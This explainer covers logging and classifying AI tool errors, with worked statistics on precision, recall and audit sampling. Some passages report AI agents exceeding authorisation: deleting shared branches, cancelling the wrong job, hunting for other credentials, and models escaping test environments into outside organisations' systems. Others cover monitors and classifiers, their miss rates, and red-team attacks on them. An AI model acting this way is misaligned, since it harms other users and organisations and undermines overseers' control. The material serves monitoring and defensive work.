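# Failure logs for AI-assisted operations: classifying false positives, reviewing them weekly and changing policy

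## What an AI failure log is and the terms it uses

A failure log is a running record of an AI tool's individual errors, harmful or not, each assigned to a class. AI tools now screen payments, scan crowds for wanted people and change software, and most of their mistakes are too small for anyone to write a report about. In a typical entry, a user asked a coding agent (an AI model that does programming work by running commands itself) to "clean up old branches", meaning disused parallel versions of a codebase. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

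The case comes from an internal log at the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several more. One user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. These incidents have a common cause that is easy to miss when each is read alone. Anthropic calls it overeager behaviour, meaning that the agent understood the goal but went further than the user had authorised. The company tuned an automatic check on its agents' actions to that behaviour, then tested the check on 52 real overeager actions from employees' sessions. A single entry is of little use, but with enough entries that share a cause, a team can identify a rule that needs changing and later use the same entries to test whether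 the change worked.

### Tools that flag, decide or act

Errors look different depending on how much a tool does without a person. Some tools only flag things for a person to check. The British Transport Police, for example, have been trialling cameras at London stations that compare passers-by with a watchlist and alert an officer to a possible match. The officer then compares the image with the person and decides whether to speak to them. A wrong alert makes the officer check someone needlessly and may lead to an awkward conversation for the traveller. A missed match goes unrecorded because nobody knows that the wanted person walked past.

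Other tools act without waiting for a person to decide. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories) checks each potentially risky action and blocks or allows it. It can wrongly block harmless actions or allow damaging ones. Wrong blocks do little harm here because the agent receives the reason for the block, and Anthropic reports that it usually finds another route with one retry. An invoice tool that holds payments also acts on its own, but a wrong hold can leave a supplier short of cash for days.

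When a tool can act, as the coding agent can, its errors are actions, such as changing the wrong target, changing too much or using someone else's password. These errors vary widely in severity, which a simple count doesn't show. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) scores harm in sessions that the company's safety pipeline had already flagged, from 0 (a reversible change on one machine) to 10 (irreversible harm to a whole company). A second scale measures how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm that scored 7 or above and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because these percentages cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure how often ordinary use goes wrong.

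### The invoice example

In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a week. An AI tool screens them and holds 200 that look wrong. Staff review the 200 and find that 160 are good and 40 are bad, for example because they are duplicates or have forged bank details. The company pays the other 9,800 without further checks, so the number of bad invoices among them, *m*, is unknown.

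| | Bad invoices | Good invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool held | 40 (rightly held) | 160 (false positives) | 200 |
| Tool let through | *m* (misses) | 9,800 − *m* (rightly let through) | 9,800 |
| Total | 40 + *m* | 9,960 − *m* | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that the tool rightly flagged. Here it is 40 ÷ 200, or 20%.

The false positive rate is the share of all harmless cases that the tool flagged, which here is 160 ÷ (9,960 − *m*). The rate is 1.61% if *m* is 10 and 1.62% if *m* is 60. It would reach 2% only if the tool missed nearly 2,000 bad invoices.

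Recall is the share of all bad cases that the tool flagged, 40 ÷ (40 + *m*), so it depends heavily on the unknown number of misses, *m*. Recall is 80% with ten misses but 40% with sixty. Reviewing the held invoices therefore gives the precision and a close estimate of the false positive rate, but recall can't be estimated until someone samples the invoices that the tool let through.

Raising recall usually raises the false positive rate too. Anthropic built its classifier in two stages, a fast filter and then a slower check on whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. With the second stage added, wrong blocks fell to 0.4% of 10,000 real actions, while misses rose to 17%, which is a recall of 83%. The miss figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

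The table also assumes that reviewers correctly identify bad invoices. A tired reviewer who mistakenly approves a forged invoice will log it as a false positive. In a study commissioned by Anthropic, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check, and reviewing prompts in the middle of a coding task is harder than reviewing one held invoice. But refusals also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which should concern anyone who asks staff to clear 200 holds in one sitting.

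### Why rare cases make most alarms false

The tool held 200 invoices, and 160 of them were good. The accounts team can truthfully complain that 80% of the holds are wrong. The vendor can truthfully reply that the tool holds under 2% of good invoices, because it divides the same 160 by almost 10,000 good invoices.

The gap between the two figures comes from the base rate, the share of all cases that are bad in the first place. Suppose *m* is 10. Then 50 of the 10,000 invoices are bad, a base rate of 0.5%, and good invoices outnumber bad ones by 199 to 1. A 1.6% slice of that huge good pile is 160 invoices, four times as many as the 40 that make up 80% of the tiny bad pile. In general:

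precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With the invoice figures this is 0.004 ÷ (0.004 + 0.016), or 20%. If 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices are bad and the tool is unchanged, it holds 800 bad invoices and about 145 good ones, and precision rises to 85%. A fall in precision from one week to the next may therefore only mean that fewer bad invoices arrived.

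Computer security researchers met this problem early. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) begins with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson then assumes a small network that produces a million audit records a day, about 20 of them from two real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson wrote that by then "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". The traffic figures are assumptions, but the conclusion holds as long as intrusions are rare.

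A tool can also look better than it is when bad invoices are rare. Of the 9,800 invoices that the tool let through, 9,790 were good (again taking *m* as 10), which is 99.9%, but a tool that held nothing would score 99.5%.

The invoice dispute resembles a public one over the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials in London. Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray observed six of the trials in 2018 and 2019. According to the University of Essex's *New report raises concerns over Met Police trials of live facial recognition* (2019), they could say with absolute confidence that the technology was right in only eight of its 42 matches. Counting the other 34 as wrong gives an error rate of 81%, while the force put its own at 0.1%. As the privacy advocate Paul Bischoff explained in Verdict, the first figure is wrong matches as a share of all matches, and the second is wrong matches as a share of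 all faces scanned. The 81% is an upper limit, since some of the 34 unconfirmed matches may have been right.

The force now publishes enough to work out both figures. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the alert threshold, true and false alerts, arrests and estimated number of faces seen for each deployment. At Wood Green on 18 March 2026, two of 22 alerts were false. That is 9% of the alerts, but the force's "false alert rate" for the day is 0.006%, because the force divides by the estimated 31,360 faces seen. At Cricklewood on 3 August, one of six alerts was false, and the published rate is 0.028%. Most deployments list no false alerts, which looks far better than the 2019 result, though here the police are assessing their own results. The record does not count people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed, so nobody can compute recall from it.

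A system can have a low false positive rate and a precision of zero. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the Metropolitan Police's rate as 0.0003% of more than three million faces. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, citing the newspaper Metro, reports in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) that the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces and got one false alert and no correct ones. That is also a rate of about 0.0003%. A single alert is too few to judge the technology by, but it shows that the false positive rate is a poor guide to whether an alert is correct.

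Precision shapes the daily work of people who answer alarms. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports a survey of 20 security analysts and interviews with 21. One survey respondent found one real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in every 200. The title comes from a lead analyst who put false positives at 99% and said the team still had to look at them. Many turned out to be benign positives, which are correct detections of activity that the organisation permits. Low precision can also cause teams to miss alarms that matter. The paper recounts that in 2013 a new detection tool at the US retailer Target spotted the malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. One security team passed the alarm on to another, which ignored it.

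### Event, near miss, incident, postmortem

Four terms from safety and security work mark out where a failure log sits.

- An event is any observable occurrence in a system, such as a login or the arrival of an invoice.
- A near miss is an event that could have done harm but did not, as when a clerk spots forged bank details just before a payment leaves.
- An incident is an event that has done harm or is about to, and it may carry a legal duty to report.
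- A postmortem is a written analysis of one incident, its causes and the resulting actions.

Sources define "near miss" and "incident" differently. Health.mil's *Patient Safety Event (PS Event)* (2023), a definition from the US military health system, uses "near miss" only for events that did not reach the patient and "no-harm event" for those that did but caused no injury. Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, asked health staff, regulators and people from other high-risk industries what a near miss is and found no clear agreement. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, count imminent threats and breaches of security policy as incidents. The OECD's 2024 definition of an AI incident, as beSpacific quotes it, requires that harm has followed.

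Most entries in a failure log fall below all of these thresholds. A good invoice that is held for two days and then paid is only an event and a false positive. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists common triggers for a postmortem, including data loss, an outage that users notice and an emergency intervention by an engineer. The 160 wrong holds would meet none of these triggers, and without a log the company would keep making them.

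### The cycle

Staff use a failure log in a repeating cycle of five steps: capture, classify, review, change and check. In the invoice company, the clerk who releases a good invoice notes why it was good (capture), and someone assigns the note to a class, such as suppliers that have recently changed banks (classify). Once a week a small group looks at the largest and costliest classes (review) and alters a threshold, an exception or a permission (change). Staff then replay old cases and try new ones to see whether the fix removed the error and whether it broke anything else (check). Anthropic went through a shorter version of this cycle with Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, which attacked the auto mode classifier with synthetic cases and gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had worked. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the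 systems it protects, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

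## How errors get into the log and how missed ones are estimated

A clerk who releases a good invoice that the tool held knows the tool was wrong and can note the reason immediately. But when the tool lets a forged invoice through, the company pays it without anyone noticing the error. That error enters the log only if someone complains, a monitor raises an alert, an auditor happens to sample that invoice, or somebody later searches the old records. Each of these channels catches only some kinds of error.

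### Overrides

An override is a person's decision to reject or reverse the tool's decision. This channel takes the least extra work, because staff already review the 200 held invoices and every release produces an entry with its correct outcome. In a year the invoice company would collect about 8,300 false positives this way, but no misses, since staff review only what the tool holds.

A log that records only overrides can lead the company to make bad decisions. Suppose the team sees only wrongly held invoices in its log, and raises the threshold until the tool holds 100 invoices a week, 75 of them good and 25 bad. Overrides fall from 160 a week to 75, and precision rises from 20% to 25%. Every figure in the log has improved, but the company now pays 15 more bad invoices a week, and the log records none of them. If the team repeated this every few months, it would keep loosening the tool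 while the logged figures kept improving.

Overrides also miss any false positive that the reviewer doesn't recognise. A clerk who wrongly agrees that a good invoice is a duplicate will confirm the hold, and the hold will go into the log as a correct catch.

### Complaints and appeals

A supplier whose good invoice was wrongly flagged knows it was good and has every reason to complain. Complaints and appeals therefore reveal false positives that the reviewer didn't catch, and they matter most where a tool acts without a reviewer. They are much less useful for finding misses, because nobody who sends a forged invoice will report that the company paid it. Some misses surface weeks later, when the real supplier asks why it hasn't been paid, but a supplier who is paid twice for the same invoice may never mention it.

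Social media companies have the same difficulty with harmful posts. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) explains why the image-sharing site Pinterest does not rely on user reports. People under-report many harms, some users seek out the forbidden content and so don't report it, and rare categories produce too few reports to analyse. Pinterest's estimates of how often users see such content also correlate only weakly with the number of confirmed reports. A fall in complaints is therefore poor evidence that errors have fallen.

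Reports from an organisation's own staff have gaps too. The inspector general of the US health department asked hospitals whether their own systems had captured harm events that an independent review of Medicare patients had already identified. According to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025), 154 hospitals answered about 266 events. They had not captured 49% of them, and for another 16% the answer was unclear. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports that staff often did not regard the event as harm, or said that recording it was not standard practice. Staff are unlikely to be more diligent about reporting an invoice sent two days late than an injury to a patient, so a log that relies on voluntary entries needs a very low bar for what counts.

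### Automated monitors

A monitor is a program that checks a tool's results and raises an alert when something looks wrong. The invoice company might run a nightly search for two payments with the same invoice number, or for two suppliers with the same bank account. This search covers all 10,000 invoices, so it can find misses, but only the kinds someone thought to check for.

*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that run language models, divides the failures into loud and silent. A loud failure produces an error code or a crash. In a silent failure, the system returns the normal success code while, for example, dropping part of a conversation or substituting a cheaper model. Engineers fix loud failures because monitoring catches them. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are scarce in issue trackers and postmortems because most organisations have no way to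 detect them.

Standard performance metrics don't reliably catch the errors missing from the log. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) cites a study by Pandey of seven ways AI agents fail in use, in which no standard metric detected more than two. In one case, measured accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five checks while the variety of the system's answers shrank by a factor of 6.5.

Monitors built on language models can look for problems that no simple rule describes, but they also make errors. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor built to catch silent failures. Its developers logged ten silent failures in the monitor itself during development. In two cases, it confidently reported that a working safeguard was at fault. A monitor's errors therefore belong in the log alongside those of the tool it checks.

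A monitor also can't measure its own misses. Meta wrote in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems now found over 97% before any user reported it, up from 23.6%. The company added that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate covers only posts that Meta removed, so it excludes any post that neither its systems nor its users caught.

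OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its own staff use has the same limit. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's work. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to human reviewers. Many of these came from staff trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation triggered a highest-severity alert.

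Even if the total were only ten million, 1,000 alerts would be one in 10,000, few enough for people to examine each one. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mostly in custom or local set-ups, was outside the monitor's coverage. But 0.1% of tens of millions of conversations is tens of thousands, far more than the number people reviewed.

OpenAI had one check on misses. Employees separately reported some interactions, and the monitor had flagged all of them. But employees report only what they notice, and those cases are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure the share of bad cases that the monitor misses in real traffic.

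### Searches of old records

An organisation sometimes learns to recognise an error only after making it for months. If one supplier reports a forged letter announcing new bank details, the accounts team can search a year of paid invoices for similar letters. This retrospective search can find errors that no override, complaint or monitor picked up at the time. It can't find anything the organisation has deleted or never recorded, and the team has to know what to look for.

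Two searches by Anthropic show how much a search's findings depend on its coverage. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had got out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Two days later Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic had contacted two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

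The first search missed a set of transcripts (records of test runs). Anthropic's staff found the set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic attributes the gap to its reliance on an AI agent for the search, which it had used because there were a great many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly.

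The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. Many of them had nothing to do with security tests. It first searched for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, for closer review by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

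Finding all four incidents again is encouraging, but four is a small test. A search that caught only 70% of such incidents would still catch all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also designed the second search after it knew what the four incidents looked like, so other kinds of incident might be harder to find. Checking transcripts at random would have been no better, because the four incidents involved only seven runs, and a random sample of a million transcripts would have had about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. A targeted search is the only practical way to look for errors this rare and serious.

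Anthropic already had the records, but the law firm Lowenstein Sandler pointed out that the company examined them only after an outside event. The firm warned clients that "Logs no one queries are archaeology." A company can avoid waiting for such an event by searching its logs on a schedule, and again whenever another channel turns up a new kind of error. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to nearly all of its internal use of agents.

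### Auditing passed invoices to estimate misses

An audit sample is a random selection of cases that people check whether or not the tool flagged them. It catches fewer errors per hour of work than any other channel, because nearly all the cases in it are fine. But because the sample is random, staff can use the errors they find to estimate how many there are in the rest. Lawyers do the same, in what they call an elusion test, when software sorts documents for a court case. *Evaluate Classifier*, Reveal's manual for one such program, defines the test as human review of a sample of documents that the model marked as not relevant.

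Suppose the invoice company draws 400 of the week's 9,800 passed invoices at random, checks each one thoroughly and finds two bad ones.

- Share of passed invoices that are bad: 2 ÷ 400 = 0.5%
- Estimated misses: 0.5% × 9,800 = 49
- Estimated recall: 40 ÷ (40 + 49) = 45%

By this estimate, the tool catches fewer than half of the bad invoices, which was not apparent from the 160 entries a week in the override log.

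Two bad invoices are too few for a precise estimate, though. With a slightly different sample, the auditors might have found none, or five. The 95% interval, calculated with the standard exact method for proportions, runs from 0.06% to 1.8% of passed invoices. At the low end, that means about 6 misses and a recall of 87%; at the high end, about 176 misses and a recall of 19%. This range is too wide to justify changing a threshold.

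An audit can find no bad invoices even in a week when the tool missed some. If the tool misses 49 a week, an audit of 400 invoices will find none of them about one week in eight. As a rule of thumb, when a sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate is about three divided by the sample size. Here that is 3 ÷ 400, or 0.75%, which still allows for about 73 misses. Meta samples views of posts to estimate how much forbidden content people see. According to Meta's *Prevalence*, the company publishes only an upper limit for very rare violations, such as no more than four views in every 10,000.

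Pooling the weeks narrows the interval. After eight weeks at the same rate, the auditors would have checked 3,200 invoices and found 16 bad ones. The interval would then be between about 28 and 79 misses a week, which puts recall between 33% and 59%. The company could then be fairly sure that the tool misses at least four in ten bad invoices.

Precision improves slowly after that, because it depends mainly on how many bad invoices the auditors find. To get the estimate to within about 20% either way, they would need to find around 100, which at this rate means checking 20,000 invoices over 50 weeks. Pooling the weeks also assumes that the tool stayed the same throughout. If the company changed the threshold in week five, the auditors have to make separate estimates for the periods before and after the change.

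Recall can be estimated fairly closely even when the number of misses is uncertain, if the tool has found far more items than it missed. In an example from ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from an association of legal technology specialists, reviewers check 1,078 discarded documents and find three relevant ones, which implies that the software missed between 60 and 810. Because the software had already found about 4,000 relevant documents, its recall is still between 83% and 99%. The invoice tool catches only 40 bad invoices a week, so a similarly wide range of misses could make its recall much less certain.

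### Errors by the auditors

All of this assumes that the auditors are right, and with rare errors even a careful auditor can spoil the estimate. Suppose auditors wrongly condemn one good invoice in every 200. In a sample of 400 they would report two bad invoices even if the tool had missed nothing, and the company would conclude that it had 49 misses a week. Dobi and colleagues give a standard correction:

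true rate = (measured rate − *f*) ÷ (*r* − *f*)

Here *f* is the share of good cases that the auditors wrongly call bad, and *r* is the share of bad cases that they correctly call bad. With a measured rate of 0.5%, an *f* of 0.2% and an *r* of 90%, the true rate is about 0.33%, which lowers the estimate from 49 misses to 33.

Few companies will know *f* and *r* accurately. An easier safeguard is to have a second person check every invoice that an auditor marks as bad, which takes very little time at two a week. This removes most of the false finds but doesn't catch bad invoices that the auditor passed. Meta may have two people label the same post, and brings in a third when they disagree.

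The held invoices need auditing too. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that checking only the discarded pile can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the piles that people have already reviewed. Suppose a second review of the invoice company's 160 released invoices found that eight were bad. The total would then be 40 + 8 + 49, or 97 bad invoices. The tool held 48 of them, a recall of 49%, but the company stopped only 40, or 41%. Reviewers wrongly released the other eight, so a change to the tool would not have prevented those errors.

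### Sampling more where errors are likely

Auditors who choose invoices purely at random waste most of their effort on ones that nobody has reason to doubt. In stratified sampling, auditors divide the cases into groups, or strata, and draw a separate random sample from each, taking a larger share from groups where they expect more errors.

Fixing the number of items sampled from each group makes the estimate less variable, even if the risky group isn't sampled more heavily. *YouTube's VVR Methodology*, Analysis Group's statistical review of YouTube's sampling, illustrates this with an opinion poll. In group A, which is 90% of the population, 5% support a proposal. In group B, the other 10%, support is 50%, so overall support is 9.5%. A random sample of 200 people should include about 20 from group B but could easily include 16 or 25, which would shift the overall estimate. A pollster can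 remove that source of error by deciding in advance how many people to ask in each group.

Now suppose that 800 of the 9,800 passed invoices came from new suppliers or suppliers that had recently changed banks, and that 40 of the 49 misses are among those 800. The other nine are among the remaining 9,000. The auditors still check 400 invoices, but take 200 from each group. They will find an average of ten bad invoices in the risky group and usually none in the other.

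They have to weight each bad invoice in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. An invoice in the risky group had a 200 in 800 chance, so each bad one found there stands for four. In the larger group the chance was 200 in 9,000, so each bad one stands for 45. Without these weights, they would divide ten by 400, multiply by 9,800 and get 245 misses, which is five times too many.

With this weighting, the estimate is right on average, and its standard error (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) falls from about 34 misses to about 23. A plain random sample would need about 850 invoices to get the same standard error. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the larger group, where each miss found adds 45 to the estimate.

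Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, apply the method to an EU law that requires social media platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation. They argue that the word should mean precision and recall, because ordinary accuracy is misleading when harmful posts are rare. To estimate recall from a plain random sample, people would have to label enormous numbers of harmless posts. In simulations, they found that grouping posts by a trained model's score and sampling each group made estimating recall much more efficient.

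Pinterest goes further and gives every post its own chance of selection. In the version that Dobi and colleagues tested against ordinary sampling, that chance rises with the number of times people saw the post and with a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. Over a year of daily samples in three policy areas, the share of violating posts was 6 to 11.4 times as high in samples drawn with the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone, for the same number of labels. A language model labels the posts, and people check a random sample of its labels. Pinterest then weights each result to account for the post's chance of selection, as the invoice auditors did.

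Using a tool's own risk score to look for its misses is circular, since a miss is by definition a case the tool rated safe. The weighting keeps the estimate correct on average, but a bad case with a very low score is seldom sampled and carries a large weight when it is, which widens the interval. Because misses can have very low scores, every group should have some chance of selection. Pinterest's formula includes a small constant so that even posts with very low scores can be selected, and it gives posts with no score yet a middling one. An accounts team that stopped auditing its long-standing suppliers would save time each week, but its audits could no longer find an invoice forged in one of those suppliers' names.

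### What each entry records

Staff can later use only what the log entry contains, whichever channel finds the error. A useful entry has nine fields. In the invented example below, the tool holds a good invoice and a clerk at first agrees with the hold.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Input | Invoice for £6,200 from an existing supplier, with new bank details |
| Tool output and version | Held as suspected fraud, risk score 0.81, version 4.2 |
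| Policy in force | Hold any invoice that scores above 0.75 |
| Human decision | Clerk confirmed the hold on Monday |
| Correct outcome | Pay; the supplier had changed banks |
| Class | Recent change of bank |
| Consequence | Payment three days late |
| Time unnoticed | Three days |
| Who noticed | The supplier, by telephone |

The human decision and the correct outcome need separate fields because people make mistakes too. With a single field, Monday's mistaken confirmation would have stayed in the log as a correct catch. Recording the version and the policy lets auditors separate periods when they pool samples, and lets the team replay the case later under a new rule. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest stores the policy, prompt and model versions with every daily run. An audit entry should also record the invoice's chance of selection so that auditors can weight it correctly.

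*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a study of 22 incidents in an automated personal assistant, argues that the last two fields carry most of the useful information about silent failures. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and people reading the output caught about 70% of them. These figures come from one system, whose owner classified the incidents with an AI model's help, and they exclude failures that nobody has noticed yet, which may be the longest-lasting. The fields are still worth including because they take little time to fill in and quickly become informative. For example, if suppliers report most of the wrong holds before clerks do, the company's own review isn't working.

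AI agents need a much fuller record, because an agent may take dozens of steps before it does something wrong. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose three categories of information that investigators need to establish why an agent caused harm:

- Activity logs hold everything that went into and came out of the agent: the developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, outside material such as web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions, all with times and identifiers.
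- System documentation and access covers the exact version and settings, a history of changes and, in serious cases, access to the system itself so that investigators can run the case again.
- Tool information covers the other programs that the agent could use, what it tried to do with them, any errors they returned and their state before, during and after.

The state of a tool is easy to overlook. Suppose the invoice tool compared the bank details with a supplier database, and someone updated the database an hour later. Anyone investigating the next day will see matching details and no reason for the hold, unless the company recorded what the database contained at the time of the check. The model's written reasoning may help, but Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always reflect how the model reached its answer.

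They designed their categories for incidents that cause harm, and filling in every category by hand for 160 wrong holds a week would cost more than the errors do. But they also distinguish what to report from what to retain, so the system can save the full record automatically while the clerk completes a short entry with an identifier for finding it. OpenAI already does something similar with complaints, letting users attach a conversation's identifier so that the company can look up the logs.

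But the full record has to last long enough to be useful. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept users' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its rules. A company that deletes everything after 30 days cannot find in August an error its system made in January, although privacy and storage costs are good reasons to delete records. Keeping only logged errors and audited cases for longer would preserve the evidence reviewers are most likely to need, but a later search for an unfamiliar kind of error would still find nothing older than a month.

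Staff can fill in most of the fields as soon as they find an error, but they often have to leave the class until later. The clerk who took the supplier's call knows that the hold was wrong but may not know whether it shares a cause with any of the week's other 159 holds.

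## Sorting false positives by cause

Each of the invoice company's 160 wrong holds this week is logged as a false positive, and nobody can tell from that label what to fix. An out-of-date bank record caused one hold and a badly written rule caused another, and both can be corrected. But the tool arguably did its job when it stopped an order ten times the usual size, even though a manager had already approved it.

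### What security analysts mean by "false positive"

Security analysts have the same difficulty with the alerts that their tools raise. In a survey of 20 analysts by Alahmadi and colleagues at Oxford, fourteen agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. But only six agreed that current intrusion detection systems (tools that watch a network for signs of attack) were inadequate, and seven disagreed.

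The researchers then interviewed 21 people in seven security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, and asked what they meant by a false positive. One incident responder mentioned "benign triggers", another name for benign positives (correct detections of permitted activity). A manager described rules that detect outdated, vulnerable versions of Java. The rules are always right, but so many companies run old versions of Java that they produce huge numbers of alerts. An analyst saw a surge of unusual network traffic and asked the networking team at the next desks, who had no idea what it was. The cause was a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the analysts.

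Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the supposed 99% of false positives were benign triggers, meaning accurate detections of permitted activity. A vendor could not have prevented them by building a more accurate detector, because the detector had no information about what each organisation allows. The conclusion is based on the interviewees' experience, not a count of alarms, and most of the centres were in Britain and worked for the security industry.

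In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues worked with two analysts at a US supercomputing centre to review each category of the roughly 14 million network alerts raised there between 2020 and 2022. At least 49% were benign triggers, 27% were attacks that failed, and 24% remained unexplained. About 0.01% of alerts in the wider four-year dataset were related to a successful attack.

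The triggers in the 49% had very different causes. Firms that the centre had hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers. Another 2.6 million were messages about logging failures, unrelated to attacks. The security team had also lost track of some of its own activity. The most persistent "attacker" in the records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a team member had set up to test the defences and never documented.

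Other organisations have found a different mix. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) reports that analysts at Microsoft's customers graded 46% of a large set of incidents as benign positives, 35% as false positives and 19% as true positives. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covers alerts from a system that monitors employees' AI agents at Uber. Analysts labelled 34% of the alerts as real problems (most often exposed passwords or keys), 17% as correct detections of harmless activity and 49% as false positives. The harmless activity came mainly from Uber's own security testers. The false positives came largely from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a big codebase, which the system had passed to a person as a precaution.

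Benign positives therefore made up more than half of the harmless alerts among Microsoft's customers but only about a quarter at Uber. An organisation that assumed from the Oxford interviews that its own false positives were mostly permitted activity could spend months collecting exceptions when it should be repairing the detector.

### Closing labels

Some security products make analysts record a cause. In Microsoft Sentinel, a system that collects and manages security alerts, nobody can close an incident without choosing a classification. Microsoft offers five:

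- True positive, for activity that really was suspicious
- Benign positive, for activity that looked suspicious but was expected
- False positive caused by incorrect logic in the alert
- False positive caused by incorrect data
- Undetermined

Munoz (2020) announced these labels in *What's New* in April 2020. Until then, users could choose only true or false positive, or skip the question. Microsoft wanted the extra detail to help customers tune their rules. In the comments, two users asked how incorrect logic differed from inaccurate data, and another asked which label covered an action with an approved support ticket.

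The names suggest a sensible distinction between faults in the rule and faults in the information it uses. But Microsoft's guidance on handling false positives doesn't follow its own categories. It lists deliberate security scans from a known address as a common cause of false positives, although an analyst using the five labels would have to classify such a scan as "suspicious but expected".

Expel, a company that monitors other organisations' systems, defines false positives more narrowly. It closes an alert as a false positive only when the rule's logic does not match what the rule was meant to detect, so someone has to rework it. If the rule detected what it was meant to and the context shows no threat, Expel closes the alert as benign. It has separate categories for internal tests, failed attacks and IT misconfigurations, such as a burst of failed logins after an automated password change.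 These distinctions are useful because different people have to act on them. For example, the IT department can fix the password process but does not control the detection rule.

| What happened | Microsoft | Expel | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reported activity did not occur | False positive (logic or data) | False positive | False positive | False positive |
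| The activity occurred and was legitimate | Benign positive | Benign | Benign trigger | True positive, non-malicious |
| It was an authorised security test | Benign positive | Testing | Benign trigger | True positive, non-malicious |
| An attack failed | No separate label | Attack failed | Attack attempt | No separate label |
| The evidence was too thin | Undetermined | Inconclusive | Unknown | No separate label |

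In *Revisiting the Idea of the "False Positive"*, Slowik (2022) takes the strictest view, arguing that a rule which looks for a behaviour is right whenever that behaviour occurs, however innocent the reason. An intruder who has broken into a Windows network will often list its user accounts before moving further in, and the network's own servers do much the same when they synchronise. A rule that fires during synchronisation has detected the behaviour correctly, but it is based on the mistaken assumption that listing accounts usually means an attack. If a team calls these alerts false positives and deletes the rule, it will also lose the alert when an intruder lists accounts. Slowik would keep the rule and have it ignore activity between known servers.

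The choice of label also changes the published figures. In an example from Google Cloud, 60 of 100 alerts are real threats, 25 are correct detections of harmless activity and 15 are mistakes. The true positive rate is 60% if the 25 count as false positives and 85% if they count as true positives. Google Cloud recommends adding tags such as "TP-Testing" and "TP-Expected" so that nobody has to label these cases as simply true or false.

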